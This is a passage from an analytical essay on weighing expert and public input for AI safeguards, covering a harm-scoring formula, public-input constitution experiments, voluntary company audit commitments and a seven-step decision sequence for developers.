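| Government takes legal action against news organizations that spread fake news | 2.40 × 5.80 = 13.92 | Nonviable |

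The paper is inconsistent about the lay score for disclosure by publishers. Its appendix lists 18.90 for that measure and 19.74 for a proposal that technology companies be open about how they collect and use data. The four examples rank in the same order with either score.

The researchers score a package by adding up the costs of its measures but averaging their lay scores. A package with only disclosure costs 1 and has a lay score of 19.74. Adding digital literacy raises the cost to 4 and lowers the lay score to 18.89. Adding control of feeds as well raises the cost to 5.75 and lowers the lay score to 17.48. Lay raters liked digital literacy very much, but adding it worsens both the package's cost and its lay score, so only a larger reduction in harm can justify it.

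Barnett and colleagues averaged the lay scores so that a package wouldn't gain points just by including everything. Averaging addresses a real problem but strongly favors small packages. Their next step probably adds to the effect. Because M, C and D use different units, they converted them into standard deviations from the average of 1,000 random packages. High and low lay scores largely cancel out in a big package, so the averages of random packages don't vary much. If every random package contained seven of the 22 viable measures against political manipulation, the standard deviation would be only about 0.85 points. A package with just the most popular measure would then be almost five standard deviations above the mean.

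### How the weights change the package

More than two billion packages are possible against political manipulation alone, which is too many to score, so Barnett and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. It repeatedly combines parts of high-scoring packages, makes a few random changes, and keeps the best results. The table shows averages across the three harms. The last column shows the drop in severity, as rated by the language model.

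| Weights (harm, cost, lay score) | Measures chosen | Range | Drop in severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1–2 | 1.28 |
| Harm only (1, 0, 0) | 11 | 7–15 | 1.76 |
| Mostly harm (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 5 | 3–8 | 1.58 |
| No lay score (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 3 | 2–4 | 1.67 |
| No cost (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 7 | 3–13 | 1.73 |
| Mostly lay score (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 2 | 1–2 | 1.19 |
| Mostly cost (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 2 | 1–2 | 1.42 |

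Packages contained one or two measures when lay scores got half the weight, and two to four when lay scores were ignored. A policymaker who gave lay scores more weight to be more democratic could therefore end up giving people fewer of the measures they asked for. The smaller packages result from averaging the scores, and don't show that the public wants less protection.

One alternative is to set a budget and choose the measures with the highest combined lay score within it. With 4 cost points to spend on the three viable examples, the choice would be disclosure and digital literacy, which together score 37.78. With only 3 points, it would be disclosure and control of feeds, which score 34.40. This method has the opposite bias, since it favors many low-cost measures, but policymakers already understand budgets.

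The expert panel was useful for removing measures that couldn't work. Giving cost no weight also switched off the veto, and two-thirds of those runs included at least one such measure.

Even with fixed weights, repeated runs often gave different packages with similar scores, so it would be a mistake to treat any one package as the answer. The formula is more useful for finding measures that stay in the package when the weights change. Openness by technology companies about data appeared in 69% of the final packages against political manipulation, and disclosure by publishers appeared in 50%.

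### Weak points in the inputs

The four authors served as the cost panel. They had expertise in law, policy, journalism and AI, but they agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.481 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These differences matter more because any panelist could veto a measure. If each panelist wrongly rejected 5% of workable measures, independently of the others, the panel would reject almost one in five of them.

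The costs also cover only the burden on whoever the proposal names. Having news publishers fact-check all stories has a cost of 3, but having the government require publishers and technology companies to check facts has a cost of 1. Publishers would do the work in both cases. The formula therefore understates the burden of a measure that one body orders and another carries out.

The estimates of harm reduction depend on a language model standing in for lay raters. In the original ratings, six or seven people rated each story, and they barely agreed with one another (their average reliability score was 0.07). The researchers then had 109 Americans rate 18 stories, with about 36 ratings per story. The model's ratings matched the averages fairly well, with correlations of 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected. This match is plausible despite the low agreement between individuals,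 because an average of 36 ratings is much steadier than one person's rating. But a model that predicts the average can still miss a group that finds a harm much worse than other people do.

A more serious problem is that the model only measures how bad a story seems, which doesn't show whether a safeguard works. A package of one or two measures reduced severity 73% as much as a package of about 11. The best measure may account for most of the reduction, but the model may also write a milder story whenever its instructions mention new laws. Asking it to rewrite the stories with an irrelevant law, such as one about parking, would help distinguish these explanations.

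Barnett and colleagues call their method a proof of concept and a starting point for deliberation. They also suggest a staged process in which experts first remove nonviable measures, the algorithm finds packages that seem to reduce harm, experts estimate the costs, and the public votes on the results. This seems better than a single score, which could obscure strong public opposition to a low-cost package. The public should also see viable measures that the algorithm didn't choose, because otherwise the language model's ratings would determine what people can vote for.

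### What developers have done with public input

After its 2023 exercise with OpenAI, the Collective Intelligence Project made six recommendations, including tests for overreliance, evidence that companies enforce their usage rules, and data on how people use AI. In its written response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and described work already under way, but it didn't name any policy it would change.

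Public input did change a model in an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot's behavior. The researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' agreement rates. A statement with 80% agreement in both groups would score 0.64. One with 100% in one group and 62% in the other would score 0.62 and rank lower, even though it would have more support overall if the groups were the same size. To enter the public constitution, a statement needed a score of about 0.72, equivalent to roughly 85% agreement in both groups.

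The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on the constitution that Anthropic used for Claude. The two models did equally well on language and math tests, but the first showed less bias across nine social categories. According to Anthropic, about half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, and the public's put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The experiment shows that a developer can train a model on public input without making it less capable, but not how much public input changed the Claude that customers use.

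*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a form of majority rule, because the chosen principles govern the model even when the people using it rejected them. The scoring method gives some protection, mainly to minorities large enough to form their own group. If the 5% of participants who object to a principle all belong to a group containing half the participants, agreement in that group can still reach 90%.

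In a kind of expert veto, the researchers also removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. Vetoes based on technical limits need to be reviewed as those limits change. An AI agent with access to email could report illegal activity, so anyone repeating the exercise would need a different reason for leaving the statement out.

Anthropic's current constitution relies more on staff and invited advisers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Anthropic employees and Claude models as authors, acknowledges external reviewers, and states that it directly shapes Claude's behavior. Anthropic has also begun talks with philosophers, clergy, lawyers and civic leaders, which it hopes might inform the constitution and Claude's training. These advisers bring knowledge that engineers may lack, but they aren't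 a sample of the public.

OpenAI has made the clearest policy change. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may come from the language model rather than the Model Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data.

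OpenAI then adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), it clarified its rules on political content for broad audiences, but didn't adopt proposals to allow tailored political content or erotica for adults. There is a good argument for caution about tailored political content, because someone who ranks a single answer can judge whether it would help the user, but not what would happen if millions of such messages reached voters. OpenAI considered such risks in its internal review, but didn't check the final proposals with participants. They might have changed their minds if OpenAI had explained the risk and asked again.

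Meta has collected preferences on a larger scale. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, which developers can use to train models. But *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes earlier projects of this type because participants give input but have no power over the final model.

Apart from the 2023 exercise, these projects mainly collected public views on how a chatbot should behave. They didn't cover whether the company should pay for audits, accept liability or delay a release. A developer could follow all the public's advice on answers to political questions and still make its most important safety decisions without consulting the public.

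### Outside auditors by the end of December

Outside audits rank well with both experts and the public, and six US companies have now promised to arrange them. On December 3, 2026, the White House published commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists as follows:

| Deadline | Commitment |
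|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These new deadlines add detail to an accord that company leaders signed with President Trump in September, as CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Both the accord and the deadlines are voluntary.

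The audits could be much weaker than those Uuk and colleagues asked experts about, which would take place before release under a competent regulator. The new commitments set no date for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, release a model in January and receive the findings in the summer without missing a deadline. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, which is a problem for people who care most about independence.

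A developer could fix much of this on its own. It could promise not to release a model until the auditor has finished, publish a summary of the findings, and state in advance what it will do if the model fails.

### A decision sequence for a developer

No fixed ratio, such as 60% experts and 40% public, suits every safeguard. Experts should have more influence over whether something works, and the people exposed to a harm should have more influence over which risks and procedures are acceptable. A developer can apply this in seven steps:

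1. Describe the harm, the people it would affect and the exact safeguards under consideration. Include options that one group rarely sees, such as appeals and incident reports, and count costs that fall on others.
2. Ask specialists which versions can't work or would break the law. Get a written reason and a second opinion for every veto, look for a narrower version that would work, and set a date to reconsider.
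3. Keep safeguards against severe, irreversible harm out of any popularity contest. People may never have heard of information security, but that is no reason to leave a dangerous model easy to steal. If the remaining danger could kill people who never chose the product, a regulator or legislature should decide whether it is acceptable.
4. Tell people exposed to the harm, including bystanders, what the other safeguards would do and cost, then have them choose. Ask separately what they would refuse at any price. Decide beforehand how much agreement would turn a refusal into a limit, and check the answers of smaller groups.
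5. If their choice differs from the experts', find out why. Test disputed facts, and change who runs the safeguard if distrust is the problem. If the two sides still want different things, follow the people exposed to the harm, within the bounds set in steps 2 and 3.
6. Try several weights and budgets. Pay first for safeguards that are chosen under most of them.
7. Publish the questions, the answers and the decision, with a reason for every popular proposal that the company rejected. Compare the expected results with the actual ones after a year.

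Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified applicants a year, and the company can afford either a bias audit or an appeal process. Its specialists estimate that the audit would prevent 300 of these rejections and that appeals would correct 80. The audit would reduce errors more, but the job seekers in the hiring experiment cared more about appeals.

Those job seekers didn't have the company's figures, so the company should show applicants the figures and ask again. If most now choose the audit, the public and the experts agree. If most still choose the appeal, they are accepting more wrongful rejections in return for a chance to be heard. They face that risk themselves, which is a good reason to pay for the appeal process first.

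The answer changes if 250 of the 300 rejections the audit would prevent would have been of disabled applicants. Most people choosing the appeal would then be accepting a risk that others would bear, so the company should pay for the audit even if the majority prefers the appeal.
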